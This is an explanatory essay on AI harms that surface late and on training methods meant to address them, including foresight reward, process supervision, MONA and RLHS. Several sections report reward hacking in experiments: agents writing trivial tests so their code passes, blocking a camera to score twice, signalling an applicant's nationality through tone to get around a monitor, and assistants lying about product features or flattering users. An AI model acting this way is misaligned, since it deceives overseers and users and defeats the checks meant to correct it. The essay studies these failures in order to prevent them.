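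*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a five-week study in which 89 people who used chatbots socially became more attached to them but not more dependent on them.

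On this evidence, a month of moderate chatbot use does little measurable harm to the average adult. The evidence doesn't show what five years of use would do, or how chatbots affect the small minority who use them most. Those heavy users are also the hardest to study by experiment, because researchers can't ethically make someone depend on a chatbot for hours a day.

### GPT-4o and the limits of approval

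In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that such failures are predictable because, when raters reward affirmation, the model learns to treat comforting people and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing.

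The case differs from action A in that users noticed the problem within days. It shows that short-term approval can mislead a developer even about faults that appear almost at once. A model that flattered people a little less might have stayed in service much longer. The quick withdrawal could not undo any decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

Withdrawing a flattering model also has a downside. Anderson and colleagues observe that users complain when an assistant is overly affirming, and again when it becomes cold. They want developers to offer a mode that users can choose, judged by outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. Measuring these outcomes would require asking users again some time after the conversation.

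### Flaws that stay hidden in software

A security hole can sit in a program for years before anyone breaks in through it. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging program, disclosed a serious hole that human programmers had introduced in 2013.

Training can favour hidden flaws without anyone intending it. Suppose raters judge a model's websites only on ordinary screens, and some of the sites break on very large ones. The raters give those sites full marks, so the model keeps writing sites that break. If thousands of customers use the model, they may all get the same flaw.

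Comparing hidden flaws in AI-written and human-written code is hard because the human-written code is often older, so people have had longer to find its flaws. Suppose people find flaws at a steady rate, after four years on average. They will have found 22% after one year and 86% after eight. A one-year-old program written by an AI would then have about a quarter as many known flaws as an eight-year-old program written by people, even if both began with the same number. A fair comparison needs code of the same age and purpose that people have searched equally hard.

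AI agents that write whole programs came into wide use only around 2025, so any claim about their record over eight years is conjecture. But waiting is less necessary for flaws in their code than for other late harms, because an auditor can look for the flaws on the first day.

### The slow loss of human influence

The most far-reaching of these harms is that people gradually lose the ability to steer companies, governments and other institutions. This concern rests on an argument about incentives, with little measurement to support it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI makes people far better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they can't.

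An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade a voter, because the result is soon visible, but it can't learn that way how to help her work out whether a candidate would create the society she wants. Reducing reported crime is similarly easier to learn than preventing crime. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author is unconvinced by the argument, fairly summarizes its central step, which is that machine learning adds to the advantage easily measured goals already have, until systems pursue them well past the point where they match what people want.

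Competition then crowds out practice without AI. If half of all hospital departments protect time for this practice and the other half, being more productive, grow 5% a year faster, the departments without practice time will do 62% of the work after ten years, even though none has changed its policy. Ehsan and colleagues recorded a small example of this pressure. When a physicist argued for manual practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." A dashboard showed the 15% gain but not the loss of skill.

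Measuring outcomes over a longer period doesn't necessarily help, as the history of recommender systems shows. According to Denton and colleagues, platforms first optimised for clicks and likes, then recognised the problem and switched to "long-term value". In practice, they mostly measured long-term value by whether users kept coming back, which can count addiction as success.

The risk of bankruptcy can correct a firm that chases the wrong number, such as this year's revenue alone. But profit and survival are easy to measure too, so this correction works best on mistakes that eventually cost the firm money. It is much weaker when other people bear the harm, as the users of asbestos and PCBs did.

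Commenting on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman objected for a different reason, that the slow decline it described would not last long. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, he argued, people would use them to build better ones and would largely reverse harms such as feeds designed to maximise clicks. If people had lost the power to reverse such harms, things would get much worse, ending in near-total loss of control.

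Shulman's first possibility depends on people being able to take work back from AI. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano gives two reasons to doubt this. There may be no comparably efficient way to get the work done, and people may be unsure how well things are going. The hospital study offers some support for the first reason, since one dosimetrist said she would now struggle to keep up with her caseload without the AI. Losing control of an institution is far more serious, and it remains conjecture that this kind of dependence would lead to it.

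### What could go wrong unnoticed for years?

Most failures that people worry about are easy to notice, such as a self-driving car crashing, a website going down, or an agent emptying a customer's account. A sceptic can reasonably ask for an example of a common task in which AI would reliably do damage that nobody would notice for months or years.

If the Polish result is right, colonoscopy may be a better example of late harm than the usual one, human employees who sometimes cut corners and leave problems that come to light long after they have moved on. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees a healthy bowel. If cancer follows years later, nothing connects it to an AI system that was switched off during the examination. The researchers found the fall in detection only by going back through the records of 1,443 examinations, each of which would have looked unremarkable on its own.

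The sceptic is still right about the many tasks in which failure soon causes someone a visible loss. Harm is harder to notice when the failure is an omission, such as a missed growth or an unasked question, or when AI slightly increases an injury that is already common. Loneliness is an example of a common injury. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that it affects about a third of people in industrialised countries, so a modest increase caused by chatbots would not stand out as mesothelioma did, and would be more like the miscarriages among DES daughters.

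### How far the comparison with chemicals holds

AI should be easier to deal with in several ways than older hazards such as asbestos. A developer can keep logs of what its model did, whereas Herbst had to ask mothers about prescriptions from two decades earlier. The developer can also withdraw a model everywhere within days, while CFC-12 stays in the air for a century. Researchers can run experiments that would be unethical with a carcinogen. Kirk and colleagues exposed people to five levels of friendliness in an AI and measured their responses, with safeguards for the participants.

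Withdrawing the model stops the exposure, but some effects may persist. Programs the model wrote keep running, and a clinician who has lost a skill needs time to recover it. The Norwegian trial is mildly encouraging about recovering skills.

Models also change faster than products such as asbestos did. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behavior toward users. The average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Data from older chatbots may therefore understate the current danger, whereas an asbestos factory manager could argue that old data exaggerated the danger because the dust had since been reduced.

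In the same study, whose participants matched the UK adult population, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort within the previous twelve months. Rapid spread leaves less time to learn from early users, and it makes harm harder to attribute because there are fewer unexposed people for comparison. Selikoff could compare insulation workers with people who had never handled asbestos. In a profession where everybody uses AI, researchers would have to rely on records from before it arrived or persuade some people to stop using it.

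The most important difference is that AI can change the people who judge it, whereas asbestos did not affect a factory inspector's ability to read an X-ray. Denton and colleagues note that AI may erode the same expertise people need to supervise it. For example, if an AI makes an error in 2% of cases and a specialist catches 90% of those errors, 0.2% of cases go wrong. If some years later the AI's error rate has halved to 1%, but the specialist is out of practice and catches only 70% of the errors, 0.3% of cases go wrong, 50% more than before. A test of the AI on its own would show only that its error rate had halved.

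## Rewarding actions by what the overseer predicts

An overseer who can't wait eight years to see an action's results can try to predict them. *Foresight reward* is reward based on what the overseer predicts an action will lead to. If she correctly predicts that action A has a 2% chance of losing 100, she scores it at −1 on the first day, and the model learns to choose B.

The overseer's estimate can be quite rough. B earns 0.8, so she rates A below B whenever she puts the chance of the loss above 0.2%, a tenth of the true chance. The table uses the earlier training formula, with β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to choose A or B.

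| Predicted chance of the loss | Reward for A | How often the model chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 73% |
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2% (correct) | −1.0 | Once in 66 million tries |

An overseer can underestimate the danger fourfold and still get nearly the right behaviour, but if she never thinks of it, she does no better than the overseer with the 30-day window. How far she can underestimate it depends on what the alternative earns. If B earned nothing, her estimate would have to exceed 1% to get that behaviour.

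### From approval-directed agents to supervising the process

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed building AI agents entirely around judgements of this kind. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice. Since the rating is hypothetical, Arthur can estimate what Hugh would conclude with far more time, assistants and computing power than a real decision would justify.

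Arthur plays the chess moves that Hugh would think good, whereas a program with the goal of winning plays moves that are actually good. Christiano accepted that this limits Arthur's decisions to the abilities of the weaker player, whether Arthur or Hugh, but he expected Arthur's mistakes to be milder than those of an agent pursuing a badly specified goal. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, while the other agent may work against its users and hide that it is doing so.

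Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, later drew a more general contrast between process-based and outcome-based systems. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* defines process-based systems as those that break a task into steps people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning. Outcome-based systems learn end to end from final results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies the contrast to an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based one imitates actions that look good in advance to a supervisor, who has AI tools to help her examine them. A compromise is to imitate human decisions but let an opaque predictor of long-term results choose between options that look equally good.

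Delay was one of Ought's main reasons for preferring to supervise process rather than outcomes. Developers can easily get data on what happens 30 minutes after an action, but for tasks that take decades, such data are expensive or impossible to collect. Ought points out that people often trust a result before they see it. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its parts. But engineers can test a telescope's parts on the ground, while an overseer predicting how a chatbot will affect its users over ten years has little tested knowledge to reason from.

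Judging each step can also fail if training passes later rewards back to earlier steps, as reinforcement learning normally does. The agent can then learn steps that look fine individually but together produce a high score in a way nobody intended.

### How MONA removes later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to close this loophole in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They designed the method to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In the multi-step form, the agent gets the score through two or more steps, none of which would produce it alone. For example, it might cover a sensor and then exploit the blind spot.

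Suppose that at step $i$ the agent is in situation $s_i$ and takes action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for the present action. The sum adds the expected reward for every later step through the final step, $T$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives more distant rewards less weight. Training therefore reinforces any early action that makes later rewards easier to earn, including covering the sensor.

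Myopic optimisation drops the sum and maximises only $r(s_i,a_i)$, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero. Covering the sensor no longer pays, but neither does any useful preparation. MONA makes preparation worthwhile again by adding the overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For action A, $r^I$ is 1 and a well-informed overseer would set $r^A$ to −2, which gives the correct total of −1.

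Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what ordinary reinforcement learning agents and MONA agents have an incentive to control. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the action, through that thing, to a reward included in the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning includes every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all later situations and rewards. A MONA agent's action still affects the future, but the objective for that action excludes later rewards, so the agent has control incentives only on the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

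Under the theorem, the agent has no incentive to tamper with measurements taken in year eight. But it also has no incentive to prevent that year's losses, except to gain the overseer's approval. MONA deliberately shortens the feedback window to a single step, so the reward can reflect later years only through the overseer's forecast.

### Tests, boxes and a camera

To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues built small environments in which they already knew how an agent might cheat. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told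 it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

Both training methods used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the reward for the code back to the test-writing step. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did much better on those tests.

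The test-writing score counted a tenth as much as the code score. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns only the test-writing score, which is 0.1 for both, so training doesn't favour trivial tests.

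Another environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent's task was to push one box into the hole. The camera would then detect the box and end the episode. An agent that first blocked the camera's view with a box could push both in and score twice. The researchers computed approval from a policy that did the task as intended, and added random errors to imitate a poor overseer. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but the researchers could still find one that gave good performance without cheating.

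An agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training also stopped doing so under MONA. This shows that the method removes the reward for cheating, as well as making the agent less likely to discover cheating by chance.

In both environments, the researchers knew what good behaviour looked like and could supply a useful forecast. Episodes lasted two steps in one environment and at most 50 in the other, so neither experiment tested whether an overseer can predict a harm years in advance.

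In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training also led an agent to get around a monitor, while MONA did not. The researchers then replaced the predicted approval with the result of letting a frozen model complete the task. Reward hacking returned because the agent, although still optimising one step at a time, learned to influence the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences, which puts them at odds with advocates of hindsight feedback. An overseer can still learn from past cases, as long as she doesn't score an action by its own results.

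### When a model has to learn the approval

Real overseers don't have perfect forecasts. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the computed approval with two simple classifiers. One predicted how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

| Training in the camera environment | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
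|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, computed approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The third row is new, and its agent mostly failed at the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

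Forecasting works better when it only has to cover the rest of one task. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that watches an agent, forecasts how the task will continue, and uses the forecast to decide whether to block the next action. Across four benchmarks, attacks and other unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 7.1% of cases with this guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with none. On three of the benchmarks, the guard's failure rate was 28.0% when it saw only the first quarter of a task and 7.2% when it saw everything up to each action. The guard learned from simulated tasks whose endings were available, and its forecasts don't cover the years after a task ends.

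### The overseer has to predict the harm

Foresight reward can prevent a late harm only if the overseer can predict it, which would have been very hard with CFCs. An overseer in 1965 would have put the chance of ozone loss near zero. She would probably have given CFCs a high score, because the dangers she knew about came from alternatives such as ammonia, which is toxic. Supervising the process would not have helped either, because the facts in the argument for CFCs were correct.

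Christiano's suggestion that Hugh think for much longer would have helped only at some dates. Molina and Rowland took four months to work out that CFCs could destroy ozone, but in 1965, before Lovelock had measured CFCs in the atmosphere, the same effort might only have made the overseer more confident in her approval.

She could instead deduct something for harms she can't name whenever an action has lasting, widespread effects. A deduction of more than 0.2 would make the model choose B over A. But it would also make the model choose B over harmless actions that look like A, which loses 0.2 each time. Avoiding A gains 1.8. The deduction therefore does more good than harm only if more than one in ten of the actions it blocks are as bad as A, and the overseer has little way of knowing whether they are.

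This method is much more likely to work when people already understand how the harm comes about. Any overseer who had read the report of the 1930 inspection of asbestos workers could have predicted more asbestosis. An overseer who has read the Polish colonoscopy study now has some reason to give a lower rating to a tool that lets doctors stop checking for themselves.

An overseer making eight-year forecasts also gets little practice, because she can't check her first forecast until year eight. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, so she can correct her methods hundreds of times a year. A learned approval model has the same problem as the overseer. Heath's classifiers could learn from complete runs, which were at most 50 steps long, but nobody has complete eight-year runs of a model released this year.

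### The prediction has to reach the reward

An overseer's correct forecast of harm does little good if the ratings don't reflect how bad the harm would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes that Hugh give a high rating only when Arthur has good reason to think the bridge is safe, and that he penalize a collapse far more than excessive caution.

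The same mistake would favour action A, which turns out better than B 98% of the time. Even raters who can forecast this perfectly will choose A if the developer asks them which action will probably turn out better. The developer needs to ask them how large the possible loss is as well as how likely it is.

Sometimes people foresee a harm and have a financial reason to disregard it, as Monsanto did with PCBs. An AI developer likewise chooses how much weight to give the overseer's forecast. If the developer counts the predicted loss from action A at a tenth of its value, A scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the same as B. A developer could do this without disputing the forecast, and people outside the company would find it hard to detect.

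### The agent must not sway the prediction

MONA removes an agent's incentive to arrange later rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They suggest that the agent could explain its reasons before the overseer judges the action, but warn that this may make single-step hacking more likely. Flattery is also a single-step hack, so MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode.

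*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a critique of this approach, predicts that an agent's explanations will gradually become more elaborate and then manipulative, and will include outright disinformation where auditors can't check the facts. It still considers this much less dangerous than an agent that learns to seize power in the real world, and accepts that the method solves the narrow problem of rewarding that power-seeking.

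Auditors can check very little when harms appear years later. Suppose a model can describe an action either frankly or reassuringly. After the frank description, the overseer estimates a 2% chance of loss and scores the action at −1. After the reassuring one, she estimates 0.1% and scores it at 0.9. Training therefore favours the reassuring description, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. If the harm takes eight years to appear, training could reward the model for reassurance throughout its working life.

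*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, an essay that reassesses Christiano's proposal, makes a more hopeful argument (IDA is a training scheme he developed to go with the proposal). An agent that seeks high ratings in the future might plan to brainwash the person who gives them. If the overseer evaluates that plan before the agent carries it out, she will reject it, because nobody has brainwashed her yet. This protects against slow schemes to change the overseer's mind, but it is less effective against a misleading description, which misleads her as she reads it.

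The essay also points out that a human can't evaluate the enormous number of plans an advanced AI would consider, so a learned imitation of her would have to do it. The agent might then find plans that the imitation approves but she would reject.

Outside forecasters could make the overseer less dependent on the agent's account. Farquhar and colleagues consider delegating the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. They warn that traders who notice a reward hack may bet that the agent will score highly. Asking traders to bet on the harm itself would avoid that problem, but such a market couldn't settle until year eight.

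MONA does not guarantee good behaviour even if nobody sways the overseer. The critique argues that an agent may acquire long-term aims because thinking about the future helps it predict what auditors will approve. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that an agent might hack its reward for reasons that did not come from this training.

### Good plans that the overseer rejects

An overseer who approves only what she understands will also lose good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and recognised its brilliance only after the game. If a human had been approving each move, AlphaGo would probably never have learned to play it. Christiano described the same dilemma on the 80,000 Hours podcast, giving the example of an AI that justifies its design for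 a particle accelerator with physics nobody can follow. He said that refusing such designs means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

Researchers disagree about how large the drawbacks of this approach would be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent will perform at least as well as that expert. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* doubts that an auditor could supply such approval. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To reward this properly, the auditor must recognise it as the one useful question among perhaps a million similar ones, which may require her to redo much of the design work. The proof and the objection are compatible, since the proof assumes accurate approval and the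 objection is about how hard it would be to get.

Refusing plans that nobody understands can still be worthwhile. If each plan gains 1 and some eventually lose 100, refusing them all is better on average when more than 1% are harmful. In Go, an overseer has little reason to refuse, because the rules define winning exactly and the worst outcome is a lost game. For actions whose effects last decades, 1% is a low threshold, but an overseer who doesn't understand the plans has no good way to estimate how many are harmful.

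In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could probably detect and patch those systems' failures before catastrophic harm occurred. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures. Their general advice suits failures that show up quickly, but is less convincing for action A.

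Competition also discourages developers from accepting this drawback. Ought observes that training a system end to end can almost always improve its score on any single measure, and that this approach displaced more structured methods in image recognition and language processing. A developer who relies on the overseer's judgement may therefore fall behind on the measures customers can see, years before anyone can tell whether the caution prevented any harm.

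## Rewarding actions after their outcomes are shown

In the earlier example, a reassuring description raised the overseer's score for action A from −1 to 0.9 because she had to judge the action by what she expected to happen. *Hindsight reward* is reward that an overseer gives after seeing an action's real or simulated results. She can wait for the real results, ask users again once they have acted on an answer, or have a model simulate what would happen next. The first two methods provide real evidence, but for action A it arrives in year eight. A simulation can show the year-eight results today if the simulator predicts them correctly.

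### Waiting for the real result

Waiting for outcomes is practical when they arrive within days. *ReLiveGym* (2026) shortens the wait further by replaying weeks of recorded events to AI agents. After each simulated day, a program records the agent's commitments, what happened, and figures such as the number of false alarms, then adds this record to what the agent reads. In another version, three agents start together, and each day the researchers accept only the commitments of the agent that has done best so far.

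A developer with eight years of records could replay those too, but a replay can show only what happened. Most datasets don't record what would have happened otherwise, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a safety survey of *world models*, which predict how a situation will develop. This doesn't matter for a rainfall forecast, because the forecast can't change the rain. But an agent that advises a hospital may change how the doctors there work, and records from a hospital that never took the advice won't show that effect.

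In agent training, "hindsight" often means only knowing how the task ended. *RELACE* (2026) waits until a task has ended, adds the final observation to the model's prompt, and compares the probability the model assigns to one of its earlier actions with and without that observation. This helps with credit assignment because each action gets its own score. But, like RUDDER, it can't take account of a harm that appears after the task has ended.

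### Asking users again later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension, BITE, that collects two ratings of the same chatbot answer. The user gives the first rating right after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel or homework. If the user later opens an email, such as a booking confirmation, that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the answer again and prompts the user to say whether they would now rate it differently.

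Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and collected follow-up ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in eight. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in three. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy no longer applied.

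A sample this small can support only weak conclusions. The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five kinds of rating. If the tests were independent and nothing had really changed, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The 71 ratings also came from only eight people, so they don't count as 71 separate observations. For example, all 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the p-value was 0.068, roughly what the test gives when four people's ratings move in the same direction.

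The repeated surveys may also have changed participants' answers, as one said they had made her more wary of the chatbot's praise. An email is only a rough sign that somebody acted on advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no objective measure of how things turned out, so they can't tell better judgement from hindsight bias. Their study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings during everyday use, but it is only weak evidence that those ratings tend to be lower.

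A larger study of the same design would still extend the feedback window by only about two days. Denton and colleagues note that diaries and panels that follow people for longer are hard to run on a large scale. Even a very late rating can miss harm to anyone other than the user. A woman who took DES in 1950 and had an apparently healthy daughter could still have rated the drug highly ten years later.

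### How a simulated outcome removes the reward for lying

*Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS), a method from January 2025, shows raters a simulated outcome before they score an answer. The RLHS paper argues that ordinary RLHF goes wrong when raters have to predict an answer's consequences, because the answer itself can distort their prediction.

In simplified form, let $y$ be the assistant's answer, $d(y)$ the decision that the user makes after reading it, $o$ the outcome, and $u(o)$ the value of that outcome to the user. The two kinds of feedback then measure

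$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim b(o\mid y)}[u(o)]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim m(o\mid d(y))}[u(o)]$$

Here $b$ is what the rater, after reading the answer, believes will happen, and $m$ is the world model's prediction of what follows from the user's decision. The assistant can raise the foresight value just by changing the rater's beliefs. Its answer affects the hindsight value only through the user's decision, so a false claim raises that value only if it leads to a decision that turns out better in the simulation.

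The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed. If the simulator gave a television whatever features the assistant said it had, lying would be rewarded again. But the simulator need not be a separate or better model. The RLHS analysis also covers outcomes drawn from the assistant's own world model. A model can contain accurate information about a television and still mislead a customer about it, and a simulation based on that information would expose the false answer.

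The team tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the assistant has information that the customer can't see about three products. The customer needs a particular feature and wants the cheapest product that has it. True utility measures how well the purchase meets those requirements, regardless of how satisfied the customer felt when buying.

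In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Two models had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, had no resolution listed. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

Suppose the customer values an 8K television at 1 if it costs $1,010 and at 0.8 if it costs $1,438, and a television without 8K at −1. The false answer looks better before delivery, by 1 to 0.8, but is worse afterwards, by −1 to 0.8. These are the values of actions A and B, so an assistant rewarded before delivery would usually give the false answer, and one rewarded afterwards almost never would.

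Experiments with another language model playing the customer showed the same pattern. When the team trained Llama 2, an open language model, on immediate ratings with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its normalised satisfaction score reached 0.97 but true utility averaged −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. A much larger model simulated those outcomes, but true utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own model simulated them.

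### Two hundred shoppers

The RLHS team then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants could ask about prices and the feature they needed, then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

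| Average result | RLHF, immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (wish to return the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS assistant. The other three differences are much too large to be due to chance. The training may also have had wider benefits. On a set of tests for made-up answers, a model trained with RLHS averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.44 before either kind of training.

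But the second rating came soon after the first, since the median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes. More importantly, whether the television had 8K resolution was settled before the assistant said anything, so the customer faced a hidden defect rather than a delayed harm. The study is good evidence that revealing hidden facts before the rating discourages false answers, but it did not test whether a simulator can predict an injury that has yet to happen.

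Buyers also learned only about the product they had bought. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. An assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and got the racks, but had no way of knowing that a model $180 cheaper also had them. The RLHS paper reports this as a failure of the method. Showing the rater the facts about all the products would have exposed the omission, but outside a simulated shop, somebody has to know which alternatives to show.

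### The dispute between foresight and hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with this approach. Their method, MONA, trains an agent one step at a time on an overseer's predictions. They discuss RLHS as a way of dealing with flattery, which takes only one step, but they worry that feedback based on outcomes rewards manipulation over several steps.

Their loan experiment shows how this can happen. Cheating returned once approval came from a frozen model's decisions. The agent had to summarise each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen model. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Anyone looking only at the outcomes would therefore have seen an unusually accurate lender.

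The RLHS team objects to foresight because a single misleading answer can earn approval before anyone finds out it is misleading. To address this weakness, Farquhar and colleagues would combine MONA with other methods, such as tools that help people check an AI's work. They expect this combination to be safer than hindsight feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different situations. A customer in the shopping task could learn within minutes that an answer was false, and the assistant had no later step to prepare for. In the loan task, the agent's influence continued through the model that made the decision, and the result gave no sign of anything wrong. RLHS therefore looks better suited to an assistant that answers separate questions, and MONA to an agent that works for months and can influence the records people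 use to judge it.

The choice is harder for an agent that can do both. The table gives made-up values for four actions. The predicted value is the overseer's estimate before she sees any result, and the shown value is her score after a simulation.

| Action | Predicted value | Shown value | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, useful answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reassuring but false answer | 0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
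| First step of a hidden manipulation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Action A, if nobody has thought of the loss | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Among the actions other than A, training on predictions favours the false answer, and training on shown outcomes favours the manipulation. Using the lower of the two values favours the honest answer, because a bad action must then score well on both. This rule would limit the incentive to manipulate outcomes but not remove it, because an agent could still gain by improving a simulated result up to the value the overseer had predicted. Like MONA, the rule would also reject brilliant plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

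The overseer can also use simulations for practice. She could predict how a past case would turn out, compare her prediction with the result, and correct her methods. The agent's reward would still depend only on her predictions about its new actions, which would preserve MONA's rule against scoring an action by its own results. The agent could still mislead her, though practice might make this harder.

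There is little evidence on how well any combination works. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that safety declines as approval depends more on outcomes. They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe, and put simulated outcomes fourth if the overseer completes the task in the simulation and fifth if the AI does. Heath began testing their conjecture but left both kinds of simulation to future work.

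Farquhar and colleagues see one advantage in a simulator that leaves out some feature of the real world, because an agent trained in it has no incentive to exploit that feature. When harms appear late, the omission is also a danger, because the agent has no incentive to protect the feature either.

### Harms missing from the simulation

Action A scores highest in the last row of the table under every rule. If a simulator assigns the loss probability $q$, its average score for A is $1-100q$, the same score an overseer would give if she believed $q$ herself. Simulated hindsight therefore replaces the overseer's prediction with the simulator's. That helps when the assistant can mislead the overseer more easily than the simulator, or when the simulator uses information she lacks. It doesn't help if neither prediction includes the harm.

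The simulation also has to run for long enough. The RLHS team proves that the error from stopping $N$ steps after the conversation is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. This limit shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, which sounds reassuring. But if the future is discounted at 5% a year, it halves only about every 14 years. A simulation of the first month would leave almost the whole of the possible error in place, and the proof assumes that the simulated steps are accurate.

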